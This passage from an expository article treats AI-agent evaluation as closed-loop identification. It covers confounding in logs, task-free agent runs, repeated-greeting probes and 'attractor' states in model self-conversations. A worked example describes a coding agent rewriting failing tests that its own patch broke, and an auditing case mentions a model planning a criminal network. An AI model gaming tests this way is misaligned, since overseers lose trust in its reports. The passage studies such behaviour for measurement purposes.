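which comes from combining the agent's two rules without using the user's. This method gives the right $g$ if the loop has enough excitation and the model describes the noise correctly. Leaving out the persistence $c$ would spoil it. With excitation as variable as $e$, regressing A's replies on the previous message alone gives 0.28 instead of 0.5. Enqvist shows that this bias is small if the noise model is accurate, if feedback contributes little to the input, or if the input is strong compared with the noise.

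The *indirect* method first measures how the excitation affects the output of the whole loop, and then calculates the system's response from the known feedback. If $G_c$ is the response of the whole loop, then

$$G_c = \frac{G}{1 + GF}, \qquad G = \frac{G_c}{1 - F\,G_c}$$

Suppose the tester adds a constant request of one unit and waits. Agent A's replies settle 0.33 units higher and agent B's settle 1 unit lower. With $F = 1$, the second formula gives the correct values, 0.5 for A and $-0.5$ for B. A tester who wrongly believed that the user reacted half as strongly, with $F = 0.5$, would get 0.4 for A and $-0.67$ for B.

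The *joint* method does not require the tester to know the user's rule. It measures how much the excitation changes the input and the output, then divides the change in output by the change in input. The same constant request raises A's input by only 0.67 units, because the user partly offsets it, and raises A's output by 0.33, so the estimate for A is $0.33/0.67 = 0.5$. It raises B's input by 2 units, because B's contrary replies lead the user to ask for still more, and lowers B's output by 1, so the estimate for B is $-1/2 = -0.5$.

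| Method | What the tester records | What the tester must know |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Input and output | A correct form for the noise |
| Indirect | Excitation and output | The exact feedback rule |
| Joint | Excitation, input and output | No feedback rule, but most versions assume a linear system |

*Closed-loop identification revisited* (Forssell and Ljung, 1999) puts these methods in one framework. Most of them minimise the same kind of prediction error but describe the system and its noise with different sets of parameters. None of them can supply information that is missing from the experiment's data. The choice of method does affect accuracy, and Enqvist notes that the direct method is usually the most precise when its noise model is right.

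For an AI agent, the feedback path is everything that turns its outputs into later inputs. A tester who has written a scripted user and a simple scaffold may know this path exactly, which suits the indirect method, but nobody has an exact rule for a human user. Nonlinearity also makes identification harder, as it does in engineering. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues, 2026) still describes the correlation between inputs and noise as the central difficulty, and reports that joint methods do not extend naturally to general nonlinear systems. Its indirect method builds a copy of the known controller into a neural network, and in the paper's experiments it outperforms direct methods when excitation is weak.

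Excitation also disrupts the loop's normal work. Gustavsson and colleagues asked which experiment gives the most accurate estimates when the output may vary only by a fixed amount. In the simple systems they analysed, opening the loop was no better than keeping it closed, and could be worse. They suggest using feedback to hold the output as steady as possible, then adding random variation to the loop until the output's variation reaches the permitted limit. A company testing an agent with real customers faces a similar limit, because too many odd requests would make the service worse.

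### The behavioural illusion

A tester who does vary something outside the agent can still mistake the environment for the agent. The psychologist William Powers described how this happens with animals and people. In Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, an organism senses an input $i$ and produces an output $o$, which in turn affects the input. An outside disturbance $d$ affects the input too. In the simplest version, with everything measured from its undisturbed value,

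$$o = U\,i, \qquad i = V\,o + d$$

$U$ describes the organism and $V$ describes the environment. Substituting the second equation into the first and solving for $o$ gives

$$o = \frac{UV}{1-UV}\cdot\frac{d}{V}$$

The product $UV$ is the loop gain, the factor by which a change multiplies on one trip round the loop. If it is large and negative, the first fraction is close to $-1$ and the output is close to $-d/V$, which means it depends almost entirely on the disturbance and the environment, and hardly at all on the organism's $U$. An experimenter who varies $d$ and records $o$ will find a strong, regular law that describes the inverse of the environment's feedback. Powers called this the *behavioral illusion*.

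His example is a bird whose eyes are fixed in its head, so it turns its head to follow a bug that crosses its view. The bug's position in the bird's view is the bug's angle minus the head's angle, so $V = -1$ and the law is $o \approx d$. The head follows the bug almost perfectly, as if the bird's nervous system converted bug movements into head movements by a precisely calibrated linear rule, but the precision comes from the geometry. If one bird has a loop gain of $-30$ and another responds twice as strongly to the same image, then when the bug moves 10 degrees, the first bird's head turns 9.7 degrees and the second's turns 9.8. The bug ends up 0.32 degrees off centre for the first bird and 0.16 for the second, so an experimenter would have to measure very small errors to notice the difference.

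Powers tested the idea on people who used a control stick to hold a bar of light still on a screen while a computer applied a random disturbance to it. In one version, the computer passed the stick's position through a curved function before moving the bar. The subjects' movements then followed the inverse of that function, though most subjects noticed no change in the task. In the simpler tasks, the stick's correlation was normally above 0.99 with the disturbance, which the subjects could not see, and below 0.1 with the bar, which was their only guide. A standard analysis would therefore have dismissed the bar as an influence on their movements.

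The illusion depends on strong negative feedback. Powers's practised subjects had a loop gain of about $-30$ or stronger, so treating their control as perfect caused an error of only about 3 per cent. At a loop gain of $-1$, doubling the organism's response would increase its output by a third, which an experimenter would notice. Agents A and B have loop gains of $-0.5$ and $0.5$, which is why the constant request moved their replies by such different amounts.

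Even when control is strong, an observer can still see what the organism holds steady. In another experiment, one stick moved four bars, each with its own disturbance, and the subject chose one to keep still. Powers could identify the chosen bar because it moved much less than an uncontrolled bar would have, given the movements of the stick and the disturbance. When he covered that bar with card, the subject lost control of it, but covering the others made no difference.

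A coding agent told to keep a file below 500 lines could produce the same illusion. Colleagues add code to the file, and the agent deletes about as much as they add. A plot of lines deleted against lines added would look much the same for any competent agent, because it would mostly reflect the limit and how much the colleagues add. A tester could compare two agents better by looking at which lines they delete.

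In *The Dispute Over Control Theory*, Powers (1993) conceded that his wider theory, that behaviour in general is the control of perceived inputs, was still a minority position. The algebra of the illusion holds whether or not that theory is right, but how often the illusion explains real findings is an empirical question. A dispute about human movement gives some idea of how often it does.

People slow down when they draw tight curves. The usual form of this law is

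$$s \propto \kappa^{-1/3}$$

where $s$ is speed and $\kappa$ is curvature, so the hand moves half as fast where the curve is eight times as tight. Researchers have found similar patterns in walking, eye movements and tongue movements, according to the review *Biological kinematics*. Most take the law as evidence about how the body produces movement. Marken and Shaffer (2018), in *The power law as behavioral illusion*, defend the view that it reveals nothing of the kind.

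Part of the case against the law is algebraic. Curvature $\kappa$ is by definition a quantity $D$, computed from velocity and acceleration, divided by the cube of the speed $s$, so $s = D^{1/3}\kappa^{-1/3}$ for any movement. But this produces the law only if $D$ does not vary systematically with curvature, and it can. For example, when a point travels round an ellipse at constant speed, $D$ is proportional to curvature and the exponent is zero.

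*Hierarchical Control of Visually-Guided Movements in a 3D-Printed Robot Arm* used that same movement as a target for a robot arm built from control loops. At low speeds the arm kept close to the target's constant speed. At the highest speed it fell behind, drew a smaller ellipse and slowed on the tight curves, with an exponent of about $-1/3$. So the relation between speed and curvature described the target when the arm's control was good, but also reflected the arm's limits when control was poor. This agrees with Powers's condition about loop gain, but it counts against dismissing the power law as an illusion in general. The exponent also varies with the shape a person draws, as *The relationship between speed and curvature differs in autistic and non-autistic tracing* notes.

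### What changes when the whole context is in the log

None of these works on feedback and movement covers language models, so what follows is inferred from their theory. It suggests that a tester of AI agents has one large advantage over an engineer or a psychologist.

The trouble with agents A and B arose because $v$ persisted from turn to turn but was missing from the record. It influenced the next reply directly and the user's reaction through the last reply. Statisticians call it *confounding* when a hidden cause affects both variables whose relation they want to measure. If the log had included $v(t-1)$, an ordinary regression of $y(t)$ on $u(t-1)$ and $v(t-1)$ would have recovered $g$ and $c$ for either agent without any excitation.

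A language-model agent carries its past in its context $x_t$, which the scaffold can log. Suppose the log holds every $x_t$ in full and the software makes a fresh random draw at each step. Then an earlier event can affect the output $y_t$ only by changing $x_t$, and no hidden cause remains. The probability of a whole run, given its first context, is

$$\prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x_t)\; P(x_{t+1} \mid \text{everything up to } y_t)$$

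The first factor is the one-step response, and the second is determined by the scaffold, the user and the rest of the environment. Estimating $\pi$ doesn't require modeling the second factor, however strongly the environment reacts to the agent. This is the direct method, and its noise condition holds because the random draws are independent across steps. Each logged output is a fair sample of what the model does in that context, even when the context is full of the agent's own writing.

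The log still covers only the contexts that arose. If the user complains after every long reply, the log contains no long reply followed by praise, so a tester cannot learn from it how the agent would respond in that case. Long contexts also almost never repeat exactly, so a tester who has only the log must group similar ones, and grouping can bring the confounding back.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a coding agent is more likely to rewrite a failing test when its own patch caused the failure than when a colleague's did. In half of the logged cases, the agent's notes include a line saying that older tests are wrong. With that line, the agent's own patch caused 60 per cent of the failures, and the agent rewrites the test 50 per cent of the time. Without it, the agent's patch caused 20 per cent of the failures, and the agent rewrites the test 10 per cent of the time. Within each group,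 the rewriting rate is the same whoever caused the failure. Pooling all the cases, however, gives a rate of 40 per cent after the agent's own failures and 23 per cent after a colleague's. This difference comes entirely from the notes. Because the notes are in the logged context, the tester can see the difference disappear by analysing the two groups separately, but must first think to do so.

When the log omits something the model read, the tester no longer has that option. A scaffold might load a notes file into the context but log only the conversation. A provider might feed a model's earlier reasoning back to it but show the tester only the final replies. The log might keep only the last fifty messages when the model read two hundred. The missing text can persist and influence both the agent's replies and people's reactions to them, as $v$ does in the two-agent example. An unrecorded switch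 to a different version of the model can have the same effect.

The random draws also stop being independent if the software restarts its random number generator from the same point at every turn. And if the scaffold generates five replies and keeps the one that a hidden scoring program rates highest, the logged replies are samples from the model and the scoring program together, so a tester could measure that combination correctly and still be wrong about the model.

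When the log is incomplete, a tester can again use excitation, randomising part of the external input. For example, a coin toss could decide whether the user's message includes a reminder not to change tests. The toss is independent of any hidden notes, so comparing the agent's next outputs with and without the reminder gives an unbiased estimate of the reminder's average effect.

That average still depends on the loop that produced the contexts. Suppose the reminder lowers the rewriting rate by 40 percentage points when the notes say that older tests are wrong, and by 2 points when they don't. The measured average effect will be 21 points if half of the agent's sessions start with such notes, but about 6 if only a tenth do, even though the model and the reminder are the same.

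## Running an agent with no task

The methods so far add external variation to a loop and measure how the agent responds. A tester can also remove the external input, leaving the agent with no task or user, and observe what it does on its own.

### Two kinds of emptiness

In an unforced loop, nothing arrives from outside after the start, but the agent still reads its own output. A tester can also remove that feedback, so that every call to the model starts from the same text. People may call either arrangement an empty environment, but they measure different things. Take the linear system

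$$y(t+1) = a\,y(t) + b\,u(t)$$

where $a$ is the share of the output that carries over to the next step and $b$ is the strength of the response to input. With $u = 0$, $a = 0.5$ and a starting value of 10, the output falls to 5 and then 2.5. This run reveals $a$ but nothing about $b$, which only ever multiplies zero.

If a scaffold returns the agent's whole output as input, so that $u(t) = y(t)$, we can estimate only the sum $a + b$ from the run. The same ambiguity arose with the user whose reactions always mirrored the agent's replies. Here too, we can resolve it with a second feedback strength, which we already have from the run with $u = 0$.

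For an agent, removing the feedback means wiping the context, notes and files before every call. Each output is then an independent sample of the one-step response to the same starting text. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, came close to this with sixteen openly available models. They wrote 36 short openings with no topic, such as "Actually," or a few punctuation marks, and collected 16,000 continuations from each model. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming or mathematics more than half the time. Meta's Llama models wrote literary text most often, though it made up only 9 per cent of their output, and Alibaba's Qwen models often produced multiple-choice exam questions.

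Within each output, the model still chose each token based on the ones it had already generated, and this was enough to make some outputs get stuck repeating a phrase. A phrase repeated at least five times in a row in 10.3 per cent of Qwen's outputs and 1.9 per cent of outputs from models made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Once the repetition started, it nearly always continued to the length limit.

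### Szeider's eighteen runs

Samples like these show what a model writes first. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) examines what happens when an agent keeps reading its own output. Its scaffold runs continuously and is a modified version of ReAct, a common design in which the model alternates between reasoning in text and calling tools until it finishes a task. In Szeider's version, each finished response starts another cycle, in which the model sees its full history and gets its last response back as a private note to itself.

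The agent's system prompt included "You have no external task and can do what you want". The agent could store, read, search and delete memories, and send messages to a human operator, who replied but did not normally write first. The software also warned the agent if its reflections became too similar from cycle to cycle, though this rarely happened in runs of only ten cycles. Szeider ran six models three times each and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns.

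In *systematic production*, the agent set itself a project and worked through it. One agent running OpenAI's o3 read up on ant colonies, proposed an ant-inspired search algorithm with a "negative pheromone" that repels, and wrote a simulation that it could not run. It then found four bugs by reading the code. In *methodological self-inquiry*, the agent experimented on itself. A Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator. It began by reading its own notes instead, and switched to predicting broader categories of action. In *recursive conceptualisation*, the agent wrote philosophy about its own nature. An Opus agent moved from the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced, to theories of consciousness.

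| Model | Production | Self-inquiry | Conceptualisation | Messages to operator per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 |
| All runs | 7 | 4 | 7 | |

GPT-5, o3 and Opus 4.1 each showed a single pattern in all three runs, while Grok 4 showed a different one each time. If we shuffled the 18 labels at random among the runs, three or more of the six models would each have a single pattern only about 1.2 per cent of the time. So the models probably differed in this scaffold, although the categories came from the same runs they classify. The boundaries between categories are also blurred. One Grok agent built a system for simulating emotions, which Szeider counts as production while noting its philosophical undertones.

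How consistent each model was is much less clear. A pattern with probability $p$ appears in three runs out of three with probability $p^3$, which is 5 per cent when $p = 0.37$. Three matching runs are therefore compatible, at the 5 per cent level, with a pattern that occurs only 37 per cent of the time. Raising that limit to 90 per cent would take 29 matching runs, so three are too few to support Szeider's description of the uniform models as deterministic. Szeider also reports that no agent asked for more capabilities or tried to persist beyond its session, but 18 runs without a behaviour are compatible, at the same level, with one that occurs in 15 per cent of runs.

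To separate the effect of the model from that of the accumulated text, Szeider gave each of the 18 histories, after the tenth cycle, to all six models and asked each model to rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (as rich as a human's). Given the same history, one model could answer 1 and another 9. The ratings also depended on the history, at least for some models. Grok's ratings averaged 1.0 after its own runs and 9.3 after Sonnet's, whereas GPT-5's average never rose above 3.7.

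### What else was in the loop

In the lecture slides *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2026) describes the runs as having no task, goal or audience, and infers that "whatever emerges comes from the model", although the loop included more than the model.

The system prompt describes the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", instructs it to choose what to explore, and includes the information that it exists in cycles and keeps memories between them. The prompt has no instruction to write philosophy. But the opening context offered little besides these details to write about, so an agent that wrote about memory, cycles and its own existence was partly writing about its prompt.

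The operator served as an audience for the agents and sometimes steered their work. The Gemini agent asked about its purpose and learned that it was to see what emerges when an agent can investigate whatever interests it. It then chose emergence as its first topic, and the operator approved its definition and supplied examples. When the Opus agent linked its own nature to Gödel's theorems in logic, the operator questioned the connection, and the agent turned to scientific theories instead. The operator later said that, being mortal, they could not make the exchange an infinite game, and the agent's closing reflections were about finitude.

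Sonnet, Opus and Gemini sent the most messages, and in all nine of their runs they wrote about themselves. The operator's replies may have encouraged them to do so, or agents writing about themselves may have had more questions to ask. A second set of runs with no operator could distinguish these explanations.

Memory makes a run look more consistent than the model's choices are. A project that the agent records in the first cycle is still in its notes in the tenth, so ten cycles on one theme may reflect a single early choice. Agreement between separate runs is better evidence, but Szeider weakened it by setting the temperature between 0 and 0.2, which makes runs more alike. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. At 1 it uses the model's own probabilities, and as the setting falls towards 0 it increasingly picks the most likely token.

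Suppose a run's whole direction depends on one token, with a 60 per cent chance of starting a project and a 40 per cent chance of starting to philosophise. At a temperature of 1, three runs will all go the same way 28 per cent of the time. At 0.2, the software raises each probability to the fifth power and rescales, which turns 60 per cent into 88, so three runs will agree 69 per cent of the time. Low temperature can't fully explain why runs agree, though, because Grok ran at 0 and its runs differed the most. Small numerical differences between servers, or different replies from the operator, could have started the divergence, and the feedback could then have enlarged it.

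### Larger tests in 2026

*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) comes closest to a large replication. It used ten models, most of them smaller or older than Szeider's. It compared 1,000 runs in a nearly empty folder with 2,400 runs in folders of invented public-service records, such as hospital staffing tables and proposals for a city budget. A quarter of the runs had the explicit task of summarising the files. The rest opened with "Do what you want." or one of two similar prompts. The agent could read and write files, run restricted Python code and end the run. No new files appeared and nobody replied, so this was an unforced loop in the strict sense.

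Agents wrote something or set themselves a task in only 16.0 per cent of task-free runs in the nearly empty folder and 18.7 per cent of those with records. In 80.3 per cent of the task-free runs with records, the agent wrote no file and continued until the turn or time limit, mostly listing and rereading files.

Claude Sonnet 4 was in both studies, and its behavior in the first was a poor guide to its behavior in the second. In Szeider's scaffold, it spent all three runs investigating itself and sent the operator about eight messages per run. In Kozachek and Srivastava's folders of records, it typically read each file once, wrote a summary and stopped. The two scaffolds differ in their prompts, tools and temperature, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

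Some differences between models did carry over from one folder to another. When models were ranked by how often they produced something, the rankings in the nearly empty folder and the folders of records had a correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But six of the ten models produced nothing in the nearly empty folder, so the correlation depends heavily on the three models that produced the most in both. One of the six, Qwen2.5-7B, rose from zero to 18.3 per cent once it had records to read. When models were ranked by how often they read files beyond the introductory ones, the correlation was only 0.19, though the nearly empty folder had just two such files.

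Kozachek and Srivastava also reworded the prompts for two models. Each model's typical result stayed the same, with Llama-3.1-8B writing only filler and Qwen2.5-7B usually writing nothing, but the rates varied widely with the wording. With the education records, Qwen2.5-7B stated that it needed an instruction in 60 per cent of runs under "Do what you want.", in none under one rewording and in all under another.

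Some of these changes are not due to the wording. With the city budget records, Llama's production rate was 53 per cent on the original prompt and between 80 and 100 per cent when the prompt was reworded. But when Kozachek and Srivastava repeated the original prompt with the same 15 random seeds, the rate was 100 per cent. Without that repeat, a tester would probably have attributed the increase to the new wording.

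Agents with more to do can be far more active. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left thirteen agents running Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for thirty hours each. The agents built towers, climbed hills, invented ball games and arranged blocks into constellations. Every hour the software reset the island and the conversation but kept the agent's notes. All thirteen started from the same state, but their histories diverged. Twelve recorded a technique for jumping onto platforms. The thirteenth never did, never climbed a platform, and drew figures on the ground in 25 consecutive sessions.

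A file in each agent's starting instructions described it as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. The exploring is therefore weak evidence that the agents would explore without that description, although the instructions mention neither bowling nor constellations. The agents in *OpenLife* (2026), which shared a chat server with people and each other, were almost entirely reactive at first, so the designers changed the set-up.

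### The same message every turn

A constant input is a middle ground between an empty input and a normal conversation. If the linear system starts at zero and receives an input of 1 at every step, with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.4$, its output rises through 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 and settles at 0.8. We can calculate $b$ from the first value and $a$ from the later ones, so a constant input can reveal more than no input.

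Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a probe of this kind, in which the user repeatedly sends only the word "hi". In one-off tests of earlier models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 warned that it would stop responding and then replied only "[No response]". Claude Opus 3 treated the greetings as a meditative ritual, Opus 4 gave a fun fact about each successive number, and Opus 4.6 wrote musical parodies.

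Anthropic ran enough conversations with Mythos Preview to describe a typical course, which is fairly regular even though the plots differ. For about seven turns, the model sounds puzzled and comments on the pattern. It then settles on some entertainment, such as a serial story, a newsletter or a run of fun facts, and makes it steadily more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns, often with a climax at a round number. Eventually the replies shrink to one or two emojis or a bare "hi".

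The weights and the user's message are the same at every turn, so this regular progression must come from the growing context. That context contains both the user's repeated greetings and the model's own replies, and we can't tell from the probe alone which matters more. A tester could replace the model's earlier replies with plain greetings and see whether it still starts a story.

The message "hi" is not neutral either, because a person who sends it forty times may be joking, bored or testing the system, and training text contains examples of how people respond in each case. The island agents also received a constant message, the same automatic request to continue whenever they stopped. They usually found something else to do, though some answered several requests in a row with only a full stop each time.

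### Why there is no neutral input

A zero input has no effect on any linear system, because $b \times 0 = 0$ whatever $b$ is. A language model has no equivalent input. Its one-step response always depends on some context, and every context, including an empty one, makes some continuations more likely than others.

In an informal test, a poster on an online forum ran the base version of Llama 3 8B, which has had no training as an assistant, and repeatedly fed it its own output. The model produced nothing structured in about twenty runs each with an empty prompt and a one-token prompt. When the poster added the line "You are a helpful assistant.", it produced sustained role-like text, much of it the same sentence repeated. This is weak evidence because the scoring only searched for set phrases. The first result also shouldn't be taken as the model's resting state, because a base model given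 an empty prompt begins an arbitrary document.

Formatting affects how a model trained as an assistant behaves without a task. Chat software normally wraps each message in a template, which marks whose turn it is. Kwon and Zou left the template out. When they put it back, the models often gave a short reply asking what the user wanted. Without the template, the model sees the opening of a document instead of a message, so removing it doesn't uncover a more basic version of the assistant. Assistant training also narrows the range of responses to vague requests. According to *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), prompts such as "Think of a food" lead an assistant model to a much more concentrated set of topics than its base version covers.

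Small changes in wording can shift those topics. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) used three nearly equivalent wordings, a hundred times each, to ask Claude models what they would like to talk about, and took the top two themes from each wording. Each model ended up with four distinct themes, where perfect agreement between the wordings would have given two and no agreement would have given six.

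Text can also affect a measurement when it has no practical effect. In an experiment described in Szeider's slides, four models attempted an impossible task and rated how unpleasant it was on a seven-point scale. Some agents had a tool that was described as restoring their equilibrium but only returned a reassuring message. Using it lowered the unpleasantness ratings by 1.17 points on average. A tool that returned an ordinary status message had little effect, so a text can be close to neutral for one measurement, but a tester would have to check this again for every other measurement and model.

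A task-free run measures how a model responds to a particular near-empty context and to what its own outputs then add to that context. Comparisons between models can still be informative, but their results are only known to hold for the starting context that was tested.

### What a better probe would vary

No single empty input is enough, so a tester should run several, varying the instructions first, and see which behaviour stays the same. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) had an agent based on the small model Qwen3-4B invent its own tasks. It looked through its files only if the system prompt encouraged it to, and then often got stuck rereading the same ones. A probe should compare a bare statement that there is no task with prompts that invite exploration, rest or useful work. Cloos and colleagues made a limited comparison of this kind by running five more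 agents with a shorter prompt and without the file about curiosity.

An agent's tools determine which tendencies it can show. Kozachek and Srivastava's agents had no way to address a user, so an agent that would have asked for instructions counted as inactive. In 32.4 per cent of task-free runs with records, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction. Testers should therefore run the agent with and without the means to ask for instructions, to stop and to keep notes. Notes matter because they determine what the agent knows about its past. Nachkov and colleagues' agent sometimes failed to record that it had finished a task, and then set itself the same task in the next run. When the researchers had it save each task with the action and outcome, its choice of tasks became more varied, though it still tended to choose stock coding exercises such as calculators and prime-number checkers.

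Testers should also compare different starting texts while holding the instructions fixed. *What Happens When You Leave an AI Alone?*, a December 2025 blog post by an AI agent called Strix, describes runs of 30 iterations with an open-ended prompt. Without new input, GPT-4o-mini drifted into repetitive proposals about what it might explore, and scored 47 per cent on the post's measure of collapse. Inserting a persona description lowered the score to 34 per cent in one experiment, but two other personas gave 47 to 49 per cent in the next, so the benefit is doubtful. The personas did change what the model ended up repeating. These tests are small and informal, but they suggest that a tester should try several unrelated starting texts before attributing any end state to the model itself.

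Testers should run the agent at temperature 1, where sampling follows the model's own probabilities, and at whatever temperature the finished product will use. Run length can change the result completely, but testing its effect needs no extra runs because the tester can score one long run at several points. A tester who repeatedly sent "hi" to Mythos Preview would typically see confusion after five turns and fiction writing after fifty, and later might see nothing but emojis.

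Three instructions, three sets of tools, three starting texts and two temperatures make 54 combinations. Running each combination ten times takes 540 runs per model. Kozachek and Srivastava paid about five cents per run, and at that rate the 540 runs would cost about $27. Stronger models and longer runs cost much more. Cloos and colleagues spent about $8,000 in total.

Whoever classifies the runs should not know which model produced them. For part of their analysis, Cloos and colleagues removed the models' names before an automated judge scored the transcripts. The tester should report results for each combination, not only an overall average. If Opus wrote philosophy in every run with an operator and in none without one, an average of 50 per cent would be wrong for both scaffolds.

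## Attractors in conversations between copies of one model

A scaffold can send an agent's output to a second copy of the model and return the copy's reply to the agent. The pair forms an unforced loop because it receives no outside input after the opening instruction. These conversations often end in similar ways, and several researchers call the endings attractors, a term from the mathematics of systems that change over time. The term also implies that a system should return to its attractor after a disturbance.

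### Attractors, basins and cycles

Let $f$ be the rule that takes a system's state to its next state. An *attractor* is a set $A$ of states that meets three conditions. First, $f$ maps $A$ onto itself, so a system in $A$ stays there. Second, every run that starts close enough to $A$ stays close and approaches it. Third, no smaller part of $A$ meets the first two conditions. The *basin* of $A$ is the set of all starting states from which runs approach $A$.

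The simplest attractor is a single state, or fixed point. Under the rule $x(t+1) = 0.8\,x(t) + 2$, a run that starts at 4 goes through 5.2, 6.16 and 6.93 towards 10. If something pushes the state from 10 to 13, it moves back towards 10 through 12.4 and 11.9. The basin is the whole number line, because every starting value leads towards 10.

Here, a *limit cycle* is an attractor whose states recur in a fixed order. For example, the rule $x(t+1) = -0.5\,x(t) - \operatorname{sign}(x(t))$, where the sign is 1 for positive numbers, $-1$ for negative numbers and 0 for zero, has a limit cycle that alternates between 2 and $-2$. From 3, the state goes to $-2.5$, 2.25 and $-2.125$, getting closer to the cycle at each step. Every starting value except zero leads to this cycle.

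A run can repeat without being on a limit cycle. Under $x(t+1) = -x(t)$, a run that starts at 3 alternates between 3 and $-3$ forever, but if it is pushed to 3.5, it then alternates between 3.5 and $-3.5$ and does not return to the original cycle.

When software samples a model's outputs, the loop becomes random, and probabilities $P(i \to j)$ of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ replace the rule $f$. The counterpart of a settled state is then a *stationary distribution*, a set of probabilities $\mu$ that a further step leaves unchanged:

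$$\mu(j) = \sum_i \mu(i)\,P(i \to j)$$

Suppose a conversation is always either philosophical or practical. On each turn, a philosophical conversation has a 1 per cent chance of becoming practical, and a practical one has a 3 per cent chance of becoming philosophical. In the long run, the conversation is philosophical 75 per cent of the time, wherever it started. But over the first 30 turns, 74 per cent of conversations that start philosophical and 40 per cent of those that start practical never switch. A tester who ran only 30 turns might therefore report two attractors, although the system has one stationary distribution and two states that it rarely leaves.

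In language models, it is more realistic to look for regions that a conversation rarely leaves than for regions it never leaves. A model gives every token some probability, however small, so a sampled conversation can in principle leave any region, unless the software discards unlikely tokens. Because the transcript keeps growing, a tester also has to summarise the state, for example by the topic of the latest message, and the summary can create patterns of its own. In *Mapping LLM attractor states*, a 2026 forum post, Bricknell used a probe prompt to look for rarely left regions. A reader suggested checking whether the same clusters would appear with a very different probe.

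A tester who claims that a loop has an attractor should therefore show that:

1. runs from varied starting points reach the same region;
2. a run returns to the region after a disturbance pushes it out;
3. runs stay there well beyond the period in which the tester first saw the pattern.

Many short runs can help establish persistence. If 100 conversations each spend ten turns in a region and none leaves, the chance of leaving is probably below 0.3 per cent per turn. This assumes that the chance stays constant, which is doubtful as the context grows. For instance, Claude Mythos Preview responded to repeated greetings with long stories, but eventually with single emojis.

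### Paraphrases that alternate

The best evidence of this kind comes from a loop simpler than a conversation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase a text and then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. In the basic version, each call received only the latest wording, so no history accumulated. The starting texts included 1,000 English sentences and 400 Chinese ones.

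The texts soon began to alternate between two forms. To measure this, Wang and colleagues compared each version with the one from two rounds earlier:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{M-2}\sum_{k=1}^{M-2}\bigl(1 - d(T_k,\,T_{k+2})\bigr)$$

Here $T_k$ is the $k$-th version, $M$ is the number of rounds, and $d$ is the edit distance between two texts, scaled from 0 (identical) to 1. On English sentences, Llama 3 70B scored 0.60 and GPT-4o mini scored 0.83. The 0.83 means that versions two rounds apart differed by 0.17 on average, whereas a text and its direct paraphrase typically differed by 0.68. Comparing every version with every other showed that the texts alternated, since the even-numbered versions resembled each other, as did the odd-numbered ones, and the two groups differed. The score alone could not show this, because a text that stopped changing would also score 1.

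Some of this could happen without any attraction. Paraphrasing is roughly reversible, since the original text is a valid paraphrase of its paraphrase. Translating back and forth between two languages gave a score of 0.87, but a perfect translator would return every text to its original wording, as $x(t+1) = -x(t)$ returns every number to its original value after two steps. Better evidence of attraction is that, over the rounds, the model predicted each new version from the last with increasing certainty, and the alternatives it generated at each step became more alike.

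Wang and colleagues also disturbed the loop, as few studies of this subject have done, by editing 5 per cent of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.73, random insertions and deletions lowered it to 0.66, and swapping words lowered it to 0.62. The alternation therefore persisted under repeated edits, though in a weaker form. A single large edit followed by several untouched rounds would test more directly whether the text returns to its old pair of wordings or settles into a new pair.

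The evidence also doesn't show whether similar starting points lead to the same cycle. Many different sentences fell into cycles, but each fell into its own, which roughly preserved the sentence's meaning. To map the basin of one cycle, meaning the set of starting points that lead to it, a tester would need to start from several wordings of the same sentence and see whether they reached the same pair. The test ran for 15 rounds, which allows about seven alternations and doesn't establish that a cycle would continue indefinitely. One exact repeat would guarantee this if the model always gave the same output for the same input, but the repeats were only approximate and the generation was partly random.

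### Claude in conversation with Claude

The best-known case comes from Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes conversations between two copies of the model given minimal instructions, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 per cent of the conversations, the copies quickly turned to consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emojis or blank messages that stood for silence. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per transcript on average. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emojis. Anthropic named the pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor state.

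In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, a researcher who set up these experiments recalls that the conversations all followed a very similar course but differed in exactly where they ended. This pattern fits an attractor that is a broad region better than one that is a fixed point.

The open-ended instructions were similar, so they provide little evidence about the size of the basin, the range of starting points that lead to the blissful state. Anthropic's automated safety tests are more informative because they gave the model specific tasks or roles. About 13 per cent of those interactions reached the blissful state within 50 turns. In one of them, an auditor was trying to draw out dangerous behaviour and the model had begun by planning a criminal network. The state was therefore reachable from very different starting points. Anthropic does not report interrupting a blissful conversation with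 an ordinary request to see whether the model would return to that state.

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, reported a larger comparison. Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several models, using different phrasings of an instruction to act freely. Consciousness was the dominant topic in 72 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5 per cent of Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's. Half of Haiku 4.5's conversations were mainly about the conversation itself, and 46 per cent of Opus 4.6's were about the performative side of the exchange.

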